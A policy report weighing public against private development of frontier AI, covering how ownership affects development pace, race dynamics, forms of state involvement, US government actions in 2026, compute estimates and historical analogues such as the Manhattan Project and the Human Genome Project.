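# Public or Private Development of Frontier AI: Pace, Risk and Foreign Competition

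## Who builds frontier AI and what public provision could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. An organisation that trains such systems is called a developer, or a lab. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. All of them are private in the sense that no government owns and runs them, though some sell shares on a stock exchange and the Chinese state steers its AI firms closely.

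Under public provision, a government or a body that answers to one would develop frontier AI with taxpayers' money. Supporters give several reasons for this, and the one discussed here is about pace, the rate at which the capabilities of the most advanced systems improve. They argue that a public developer could go more slowly and take more care. Opponents reply that private firms abroad would keep going, so the public developer would lose ground and nobody would be safer.

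### Why the developers are private

Before frontier AI earns anything, a developer has to pay for computing power (compute), which means many thousands of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Private investors have funded this because they expect the winning companies to become enormously valuable. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), in which the policy researcher Kalash argues for limited public stakes, points out that such valuations rest on hopes of future dominance,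 while the business itself is uncertain and still needs a lot of capital. Investors who paid these prices have an obvious reason to dislike delay.

A large government could raise the money too. Staff are harder to acquire, because experienced researchers are scarce and can leave. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that a nationalised lab could fall behind despite privileged access to state compute if its best researchers left or its work slowed. The essay also notes that the American labs are deeply tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products. A government that wanted only the part that trains models would have to separate it from those commitments and products.

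### The dispute

Developers feel pressure to move faster because a rival might get there first. This pressure, usually called race dynamics, can affect people who would prefer to slow down. Some Anthropic employees asked in the autumn of 2026 whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI and others would do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself without damaging itself, according to a *New York Times* piece that Hashim and colleagues quote.

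In a race to the bottom, rivals cut safety work to gain speed, for instance by shortening the tests before a release because a competitor is about to launch. Rivalry can also lead to a race to the top. If customers, staff or regulators reward caution, developers may compete to be seen as safer, though they could gain that reputation without becoming safer.

In this report, a lead is the time a follower working at full speed would need to reach the leader's present capability. Pacing means limiting the rate of capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

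The case for a public developer starts from what a private one loses by waiting. A company that holds back a finished model for six months gives its rivals six months of sales, has to explain itself to shareholders, and may lose researchers to a firm that has not paused. Its managers can believe that everyone should slow down and still have good reason not to go first. A public developer is funded by appropriation and has no share price to defend. If it were the only developer in the country, it would have no domestic rival either. It could then hold back a model until the tests were finished, or stop a training run because of a worrying result, and still have its budget the following year. The journalist Ackerman (2026) favours nationalisation for a different reason. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs.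 This argument is about danger and power, and would apply even if public ownership changed nothing about speed.

Opponents accept most of this argument but object that a public body would have "no rival to fear" only at home. Suppose the United States merged its developers into a single public body that took twice as long over each step. A foreign company would still have its investors and customers, and would now have a chance to take the lead. If the American lead ran out, the most capable system in the world would belong to a developer outside the public body's control, perhaps one that tests less. The country would have given up its influence over the technology in exchange for only a delay. President Donald Trump made a brief version of this argument in May 2026, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing "to get in the way of that lead", as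 Newsday reported. Another objection does not depend on foreign competition. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always on the same grounds, and that the United States should reject them this time too.

Both sides can agree that competition makes developers hurry, but they disagree about whether removing it in one country is worth much while it continues elsewhere.

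### Forms of public provision

"Nationalisation" is a poor name for the full range of options, because a government can gain considerable control over a developer without owning it, or hold a stake that gives it no control. The table lists six forms of state involvement, ordered roughly by how much control the state has.

| Form | Who owns the developer | Who sets its pace | Do private rivals remain at home? |
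|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Private shareholders | The developer, unless the state can refuse a release | Yes |
| Government equity | Private shareholders and the state | The developer's management, unless the state has enough votes to overrule it | Yes |
| Public option | The state | The public body, for its own models only | Yes |
| Public-private partnership | Usually private shareholders | Company and government, by contract | Yes |
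| One central project | The state, the companies jointly, or an alliance of states | The project's governing body | No, if every developer joins |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The government | No, if it takes every developer |

Reporting and testing rules vary widely in strictness. The mildest only require a developer to tell the government what it is doing. President Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers of powerful models disclose safety-test results and large computing clusters. The strictest rules require a licence before a model can go on sale. The order of the table is only rough, because a licensing authority owns nothing but can slow every developer in the country at once, which a part-owner of a single firm cannot do.

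A public option is a publicly run developer that works alongside private ones, much as a public broadcaster works alongside commercial channels. It could build models for schools and hospitals, or do safety research that has no buyer. It could not slow the frontier by going slowly itself, because private developers would overtake it.

In a partnership, the government supplies something the company needs, such as money, compute, electricity or a large contract, and gets a say in return. India's government supports domestic developers with public funds and compute, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. For the United States, The Cairo Review predicts an arrangement like the defence industry's, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and government priority in a crisis. Such an arrangement may well speed up development, because priority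 access to chips and electricity makes a developer faster, and a defence ministry that pays for capability will usually want it soon.

One central project and full nationalisation are easily confused. Centralisation merges the frontier projects of a country or an alliance into one, which could be owned by a consortium of private companies. Nationalisation transfers ownership to the government, but if a government took over only one lab, the others would still be racing against it. The argument from patience requires both a single project and public control of it. Even then, foreign developers would remain, as they do under every form in the table.

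### What the United States did in 2026

By December 2026 Washington had gone furthest with testing and early access, and it had talked about equity. Ownership was still private.

Early in the year, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the question public. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for government and classified use on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review treats the dispute as one about who decides how the models are used, a question that full nationalisation would also settle.

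The administration then drafted an executive order on early access to new models. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and signed a lighter version on 2 June. That version cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a narrow form of government AI testing. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose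 those partners. Developers' participation is optional, and under a separate clause, the section cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

In practice, the government may have gone beyond the order's text. Several AI executives reportedly believe that it now expects early access and constant consultation before a big launch, and that same summer officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's existing approach. That was a passing remark by journalists, and the order's wording suggests otherwise. Still, a company that depends on federal goodwill for contracts and chips may not feel free to decline a voluntary request.

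Talk of equity began in the same week as the order. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that on 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had argued along similar lines days before. Sanders wants a public stake of 50 percent, far more than the companies have suggested.

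OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to which it would donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In early July the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading AI company hand over a 5 percent stake, as summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

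Public equity by itself changes who profits but does not slow development, because managers and boards decide when to train and release a model, and a shareholder without votes cannot make them wait. Kalash wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended and preferably no seats on the board, so that politicians cannot dictate what models say or protect a favoured firm. Those protections are sensible, but they also remove any power to set the pace. The financial incentive may even favour speed, since a state that owns shares gains when the company grows. Kalash worries that such a state would investigate the company less and hesitate to impose liability on it. Techdirt asks who bears the loss if AI valuations fall.

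If the government held a 50 percent stake in OpenAI and its shares carried votes, it could block decisions and perhaps appoint enough directors to order a slowdown. That power would come from the votes rather than from ownership alone. OpenAI would still face the same competitive pressure unless the government also bought stakes in its competitors and told all the companies to slow down together.

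In the autumn the administration turned to safety oversight. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".

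The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board-level review of compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, set no date by which the auditors must finish and do not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

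Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies and is the only one that provides for pacing. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. All three would leave the developers privately owned.

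## How public ownership changes a developer's speed

Public ownership changes several things that set a developer's pace, and some of the changes would make it faster. Supporters of a patient public developer may therefore be wrong to assume that a government could choose to go slowly, and many opponents may be wrong to assume that it would be slow whether it wanted to be or not.

### Money and compute

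A rich government that wanted to move quickly could carry out a very large training run. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated the largest run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government started a national project and pooled the private sector's chips. The estimate assumed spending at the rate of earlier crash programmes. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of gross domestic product at its peak, and the same share today would be about $122 billion a year. The Apollo programme cost about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year today.

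Berg and Ho put the national project's training run at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and researchers compare the size of training runs by counting them. The largest model at the time, xAI's Grok 3, had taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the national project's run would have been about 500 times as large.

One of Berg and Ho's two calculations starts from the budget. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. They assume a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth spent on things other than hardware, and chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent each year. If those chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, in a low-precision number format that doubles their output, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The other calculation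 projects Nvidia's American sales forward and gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

A cluster of that size would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the project's orders take priority over other customers' orders.

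The estimate rests on the strong assumption that money and political support will be ample. It also leaves out the price rises that buying on this scale would cause, and the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. Berg and Ho add that engineers have to make smaller trial runs before they risk a huge one, and that these take time regardless of funding.

Private investors have since outspent this hypothetical government. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, now puts capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. The comparison is loose, because most AI compute probably goes to things other than frontier AI. Still, the market can now supply money on the scale of Apollo without the government. If nationalisation scared investors away, the government would have to replace their spending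 before the project gained anything.

Pooling compute could still help. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that putting the country's compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had. The compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would bring scaling forward by roughly a year, but only once. After that, the project could grow no faster than the supply of chips and electricity.

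Data centres and chip factories take years to build or upgrade, whether the developer is public or private. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A government can use emergency powers to have its orders filled first, but those powers do not speed up the factory's production.

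Annual budgets could also slow a public developer. A data centre takes years to build, but Congress votes on most spending annually and sometimes fails to agree in time. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood asks what would happen to a public cluster during such a funding lapse. Lockwood, who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, kept getting paid through one lapse only because the employer was a contractor. At a private company, shareholders would object if a building full of chips sat idle for days.

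Politics may slow construction too. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that legislators would fight over which district got the data centre, and that later administrations might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. This is an opinion piece, but it cites the conditions Congress attached to subsidies for chip factories as a precedent.

### Researchers and decisions

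Public ownership slows a developer down most plainly in hiring. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (The Free Press, March 2026). According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen observes that top researchers command tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. Private firms built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more willing to direct the economy. Cowen expects nationalisation to wreck the companies that drive progress and hand the lead to competitors.

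Some supporters of public AI think the pay gap matters less. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper from September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that no such staff exists in AI, and that to compete, the government would have to pay some researchers more than it pays the president. Lockwood adds that these researchers would still face slow decisions by consensus and colleagues who can't be fired. Lockwood is drawing on experience, and neither side gives figures on AI recruitment.

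Secrecy would shrink the pool of researchers further. American security clearances normally go only to citizens and can take months, and the labs employ many researchers from abroad. A public project could keep these people if it published its work, but would lose many of them, perhaps to a foreign competitor, if it were classified. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise whose participants doubted that the government could manage frontier development directly, because the talent is so specialised and dispersed. They did think the government could help protect the labs from spies.

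Much of the hiring problem comes from civil-service rules, which a government can avoid while still owning the laboratory. The US Department of Energy funds Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for instance, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. Congress could set up a frontier lab in the same way and let the contractor pay market salaries. This would remove much of the disadvantage in hiring, though voters may object to spending public money on eight-figure pay packages.

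Public ownership makes it harder for a developer to decide quickly. The head of a private lab can move chips from one experiment to another without asking anybody outside the company, while the head of a public lab has to consider ministers, auditors and legislators, and may need a formal tender for large purchases. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a government with its own engineers would at least avoid the delays of contracting work out. Lockwood flatly denies that in-house work is quicker.

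Political owners can also overrule a manager for reasons unrelated to the work. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute describes how the Trump administration used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A public AI lab might have to keep a failing project going for similar reasons, which would waste money and chips without making anything safer.

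### Parallel attempts and the reward for winning

Thierer's main argument is that markets reveal which ideas work because many people can try them. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. If one agency decides which technical approach to support, a good idea that the agency dislikes has no other source of support.

Replacing several labs with one might slow progress by reducing the number of independent attempts. If five labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of finding an important improvement in a given year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. With a single lab making one attempt, it is 20 percent.

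The real loss would be smaller. Rival labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their chances of success are not independent, and a merged lab could run five teams at once if its managers were willing. Rivals also repeat one another's work. Grok 3 was the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Developers will have spent heavily on many of them to learn similar things. A merged project could use that compute for one much larger run or for many different small ones. Whether a merger slows frontier progress therefore depends on whether good ideas or chips are scarcer, and on how much disagreement its managers tolerate.

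A public developer would be more patient, the argument goes, because it would not be rewarded for finishing first. Researchers at a private lab also stand to gain from finishing first because they own some of its shares, while civil servants would gain little from a win and lose little from a delay.

However, a public lab also has no need to sell anything, which could make it faster. Chips that a company would use to serve chatbot customers could go to research instead, and the lab could even train models that no company would pay for. Under a proposal published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors" in data centres cut off from the internet, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour before it appears elsewhere. The purpose is safety, but such a project would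 also push the frontier forward.

### When slowness is part of the plan

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the government should turn the two companies into public agencies if their share prices collapse. They doubt that the companies will ever make lasting profits, because models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away.

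Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under the supervision of Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion a year in research and development. The data centres would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Pay would follow civil-service scales, and employees who disliked this could leave. The labs would stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and try to make AI as useful as possible. The government would decide how much training to do by weighing its cost and benefit to the public, which would end what they call "perpetually dueling training runs".

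Nearly every part of this plan would slow the two labs, which is partly what Schneier and Sanders intend. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), they acknowledged that public AI might mean slower innovation because of ethical scrutiny, political constraints and weaker competition, but said that wider access to the technology would be worth it. They also thought the slowdown was far from certain.

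The plan depends on a crash that has not happened. A crash would make civil-service pay easier to impose, because researchers would have fewer rich employers to move to, but it would not remove the competitors that Schneier and Sanders themselves describe as only a few months behind.

The subtitle of Cowen's essay makes the same objection, that the government may want to slow AI development but America's enemies won't. Cowen also says, in the closing passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), that the biggest risk comes from governments and not from AI companies. The government with the most powerful systems might become "the bad guy itself", and Cowen includes the United States, citing the Vietnam War as an example. For someone with this fear, a fast and competent national project would be worse than a slow one.

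Sitaraman and Pascal nearly reverse Schneier and Sanders's view on speed, writing that public AI "would bolster innovation". They want a public option with its own data centres, and rules for private firms somewhat like those for utilities. They cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on the many technologies that began in federal programmes. They also expect a public option to push private suppliers to offer better terms, because an agency that can build its own system can refuse a bad offer.

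Lockwood is unconvinced that the AI industry would move faster with the government involved, and asks to see the full argument. Lockwood argues that the government has been a great innovator where there was no profit to be made, as with the Moon landings, whereas AI is already profitable as part of other products. Lockwood also disputes that the industry lacks competition, citing how many of its employees work more than 60 hours a week.

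The two sides are partly talking about different things. Sitaraman and Pascal mostly describe redirecting innovation toward veterans' benefits, disease, national defence and AI safety. A public lab could do well at all of these without ever training the world's most capable model. Their claim about competition bears more directly on pace, but it depends on a public lab being good enough to threaten the private ones. The Department of Energy's AI programme, which they call a step in the right direction, had a budget request of $455 million, an amount the AI industry now spends on capital equipment in about four hours.

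### What private owners cut

A developer can be slow without being careful. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a model that helps to separate slowness from care. It examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor, with prisons as the main example. The model assumes that no contract can specify everything about quality. A company that runs a prison can therefore hire cheaper guards, and make the prison more dangerous, without breaking its contract.

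In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Cost-cutting effort *e* saves *c(e)* but does damage *b(e)* to quality. Improvement effort *i* adds *β(i)* after expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. Society does best when the manager increases both kinds of effort until the last unit only just pays for itself, with the damage to quality included:

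*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* and *β′(i) = 1*

The prime mark means the gain or loss from one more unit of effort.

The owner of the facility decides which changes to allow. Private owners can cut costs without asking anyone, so they keep the whole saving and ignore the damage. If they improve quality, they earn more only if the government agrees to pay more, and the model has the two sides split that gain equally. A private owner therefore stops at:

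*c′(e) = 1* and *½β′(i) = 1*

A public manager needs the government's permission for either change. The two bargain over the saving minus the damage, so the damage counts. But the manager again gets only half of the gain, and less than half if the government could hire someone else to carry out the idea. Hart and colleagues use *λ* for the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular manager, which gives:

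*(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* and *(λ/2)β′(i) = 1*

Private owners cut costs too much and invest too little in improvement. Public managers cut costs too little and invest even less in improvement than private owners do, unless the managers are irreplaceable (*λ* = 1). Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

Which form of ownership produces the larger total gain can depend on how much cost-cutting damages quality. As a made-up example, let *c(e)* = 4√*e*, *β(i)* = 4√*i* and *λ* = ½. If each dollar saved does 25 cents' worth of damage to quality, the total gain is 5 under private ownership and 2.7 under public ownership. If the damage is 75 cents, the gains are 1 and 1.9.

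Safety work resembles the quality that Hart and colleagues have in mind, though they do not discuss AI. A law can require a developer to test a model before release, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly testers should look for problems or how seriously managers should take a worrying result. A developer can save weeks by doing this work badly and still meet every written requirement. Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be treated as another incomplete contract, so their argument covers licensed private labs as well as those with government contracts. If saving time counts as saving cost, their model predicts that private labs will release too early and public labs will be slower than they need to be.

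It also predicts that a public lab would be worse at inventing new safety methods, because its staff gain less from a good idea. This matters if the main problem is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. The exception is a lab whose researchers are hard to replace, since they can bargain for a reward. Top AI researchers are probably hard to replace, but a rigid civil-service pay scale would stop the government from rewarding them. The pay rule that Schneier and Sanders propose could therefore weaken the safety research that a public lab is supposed to be good at.

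AI differs from prisons in ways that change the result. The basic economic model has no competition between suppliers. Hart and colleagues point out that when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a private supplier loses business if its work is bad, and private ownership does very well. Customers can tell whether an AI model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and most of that harm would fall on other people. The economic model also assumes that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves. A skipped test that led to a catastrophe would do far more damage than it saved, which strengthens the case for public ownership.

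The case is weaker if the government does not want what the public wants. In the basic model, the official who approves changes wants what is best for society, but a defence ministry that badly wanted a new capability might approve the same shortcuts as a private owner would. Hart and colleagues discuss two other failures. Corrupt politicians tend to privatise too much because they can take a bribe for the sale, and politicians who want to reward public-sector unions privatise too little.

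### Today's public developers

The best-documented public developer is a Swiss partnership between two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. They build Apertus, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and also publish the training data and code. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme behind Apertus began in December 2023 with more than 10 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI, and has received 20 million Swiss francs from the body that oversees the federal universities. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the chip time would be worth about $30 million.

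The largest of the first models came out in September 2025 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), reports that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. The table compares this training run with those of two private models and Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project.

| System | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
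|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | xAI | 4 × 10²⁶ | 60 |
| US national project (hypothetical, 2027) | US government | 2 × 10²⁹ | 30,000 |

Apertus came out two and a half years after GPT-4 and used a third as much compute. Winkler judged in *Apertus tested* that the first version could not catch up with the leading models.

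The second version, Apertus 1.5, followed in July 2026. The team continued training the existing models, which can now take in images and reason before they answer (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the logged training runs used about 2 million GPU-hours, and the whole project was allocated 9 million. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and a narrowing gap, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make it hard for Apertus to compete.

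Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said at the July launch that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search the records of the local parliament. For jobs like these, openness and privacy can matter more than having the most capable model.

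Schneier and Sanders also name Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI labs. Spain's ALIA models and Singapore's SEA-LION models focus on national and regional languages that commercial developers serve less well, so they too are a poor guide to how a public lab would do in a race. In the United States, the Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission. The order that created it in November 2025 compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the Hamiltonian Journal describes it as a scientific platform for the 17 national laboratories, with no way to use the private sector's ability to build at scale.

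Apertus does not establish that public developers are slow, because a private start-up with 10 million GPU-hours would also be far behind xAI. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3, which came out in April 2024 with a version of the same size, trained on about the same amount of text. Apertus reached that scale 17 months later, but the Swiss had started only in December 2023, which explains much of the delay. The team also chose to publish everything and to work within European data rules. Those choices reflect a public mission, though a private lab could make them too.

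Still, the small budget may be partly a result of public ownership. A parliament can't expect a profit, and it has to weigh AI spending against hospitals and pensions and defend the choice every year. It would probably spend on the scale Berg and Ho imagine only if it thought the country's safety depended on being first. A government that thought so would be unlikely to let its lab work slowly.

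## Public and private developers in earlier technology races

Several government projects in earlier technology races set target dates, which allows a rough comparison of speed. Budgets in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Who ran it | Budget | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army, with private contractors | About $2.2 billion | Atomic bomb by January 1945 | First test in July 1945 |
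| Human Genome Project | US government agencies, with partners abroad | About $3 billion | Complete sequence by 2005 | April 2003 |
| Celera's genome | Private company | About $300 million | Complete sequence by 2001 | Incomplete draft in February 2001 |
| Falcon 9 rocket | SpaceX, partly with NASA's money | Just over $300 million | First flight in 2007 | June 2010 |
| Fifth Generation computers | Japanese government | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Intelligent computers for the 1990s | Working parallel computers by 1992, without the intelligence |

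The public projects were not consistently slower than the private ones. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, while Falcon 9 flew about three years late. But target dates can be too cautious or too optimistic, so a missed one may reflect a bad forecast as much as slow work.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. At the start of 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton drew up a schedule that called for a bomb by January 1945. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the project in September 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico less than three years later, about six months behind Compton's schedule.

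The Army owned the Manhattan Project, but companies and universities did much of the work. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history, compares General Leslie Groves's organisation to a large construction company that bought sites, hired subcontractors and built housing. The chemical company DuPont, which took on the mass production of plutonium, insisted on a one-dollar fee and on leaving all patents to the government, according to the Nuclear Museum.

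A public owner can also put speed ahead of care if it wants the result badly enough. Unlike the private owners in Hart and colleagues' model, DuPont could not profit from cutting corners, but the government's schedule left its engineers no time for rigorous tests or a pilot plant. They relied on their best judgement to scale up an experimental reactor in Chicago by a factor of thousands.

The government hurried because it feared a German bomb, and the same fear led physicists such as Richard Feynman to join the project. Yet the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, before Groves took charge. The notes to *The Manhattan Project* explain that the Americans had little reliable intelligence about it and learned the truth only late in the war. So for most of its life the project was racing a programme that had already foundered. It did not slow down after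 Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test followed in July and the attacks on Japan in August. Supporters of a patient public developer should find this worrying, although the war with Japan still gave the government a reason to hurry.

An AI project would share some of these conditions. It would rely on private contractors, since no government makes its own advanced chips or has a staff that trains frontier AI. But DuPont gave up little by working for a dollar, because it had no other customers for plutonium, whereas an AI company would have to turn away from a large commercial business. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, but it would have neither an economy already organised for war nor scientists who saw the work as a wartime duty and had few better-paid alternatives.

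The feared rival this time would be China. American officials know far more about Chinese AI than Groves knew about the German bomb program, because Chinese developers release many open-weight models. Officials know less about the models those developers do not release.

The biggest difference may be that the Manhattan Project had a clear endpoint, a working bomb, while frontier AI has no agreed finish line. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the project's four devices at $5 billion each in 1996 prices, which together is less than a third of what the country spent on tanks. A government can sustain a burst of spending like that for three years. A public AI developer would have to stay ahead year after year, which the Manhattan Project never had to do.

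### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A public developer and a private one in the same country competed directly to sequence the human genome. The public project began in 1990 and aimed to sequence all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed Celera, a company that intended to do the same within three years. The public project then moved its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public laboratories finished their sequence in April 2003.

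The public laboratories sequencing the human genome had no shareholders and nothing to sell, but competition from a private company, Celera, seems to have made them work faster. They also temporarily accepted lower quality. They had originally aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but produced a draft first to get most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible. Many observers credited Celera with this change of plan. Some of the acceleration would probably have happened without Celera, because faster sequencing machines were arriving in the same years.

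Celera's speed was partly due to the public project. Since 1996 the public laboratories had followed the "Bermuda rules", which required them to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera could add those sequences to its own, and it charged customers for access to its data. A public AI developer that published its methods would likewise help private competitors keep up.

Celera's terms also made it possible to test how ownership affects other people's research. Between 2001 and 2003, academics could use the company's data free for non-commercial work. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to turn a Celera gene into a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public laboratories would release the same genes by 2003, but some did not want to wait.

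Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked what later happened to these genes. Of 27,882 known human genes, Celera had held 1,682 for up to two years. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

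That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the public laboratories had targeted genes with known medical value first and left less promising ones for Celera. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public laboratories sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which they sequenced it. The number of publications per year on the two groups soon converged, but scientists still knew less about the genes that Celera had held for the extra year. The gap was consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. Across the different tests, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent.

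Williams does not conclude that Celera did more harm than good. If Celera's entry led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, the benefits may have outweighed the loss of research that its licences discouraged. A government could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the gene sequences immediately, which would have rewarded speed without the licence restrictions.

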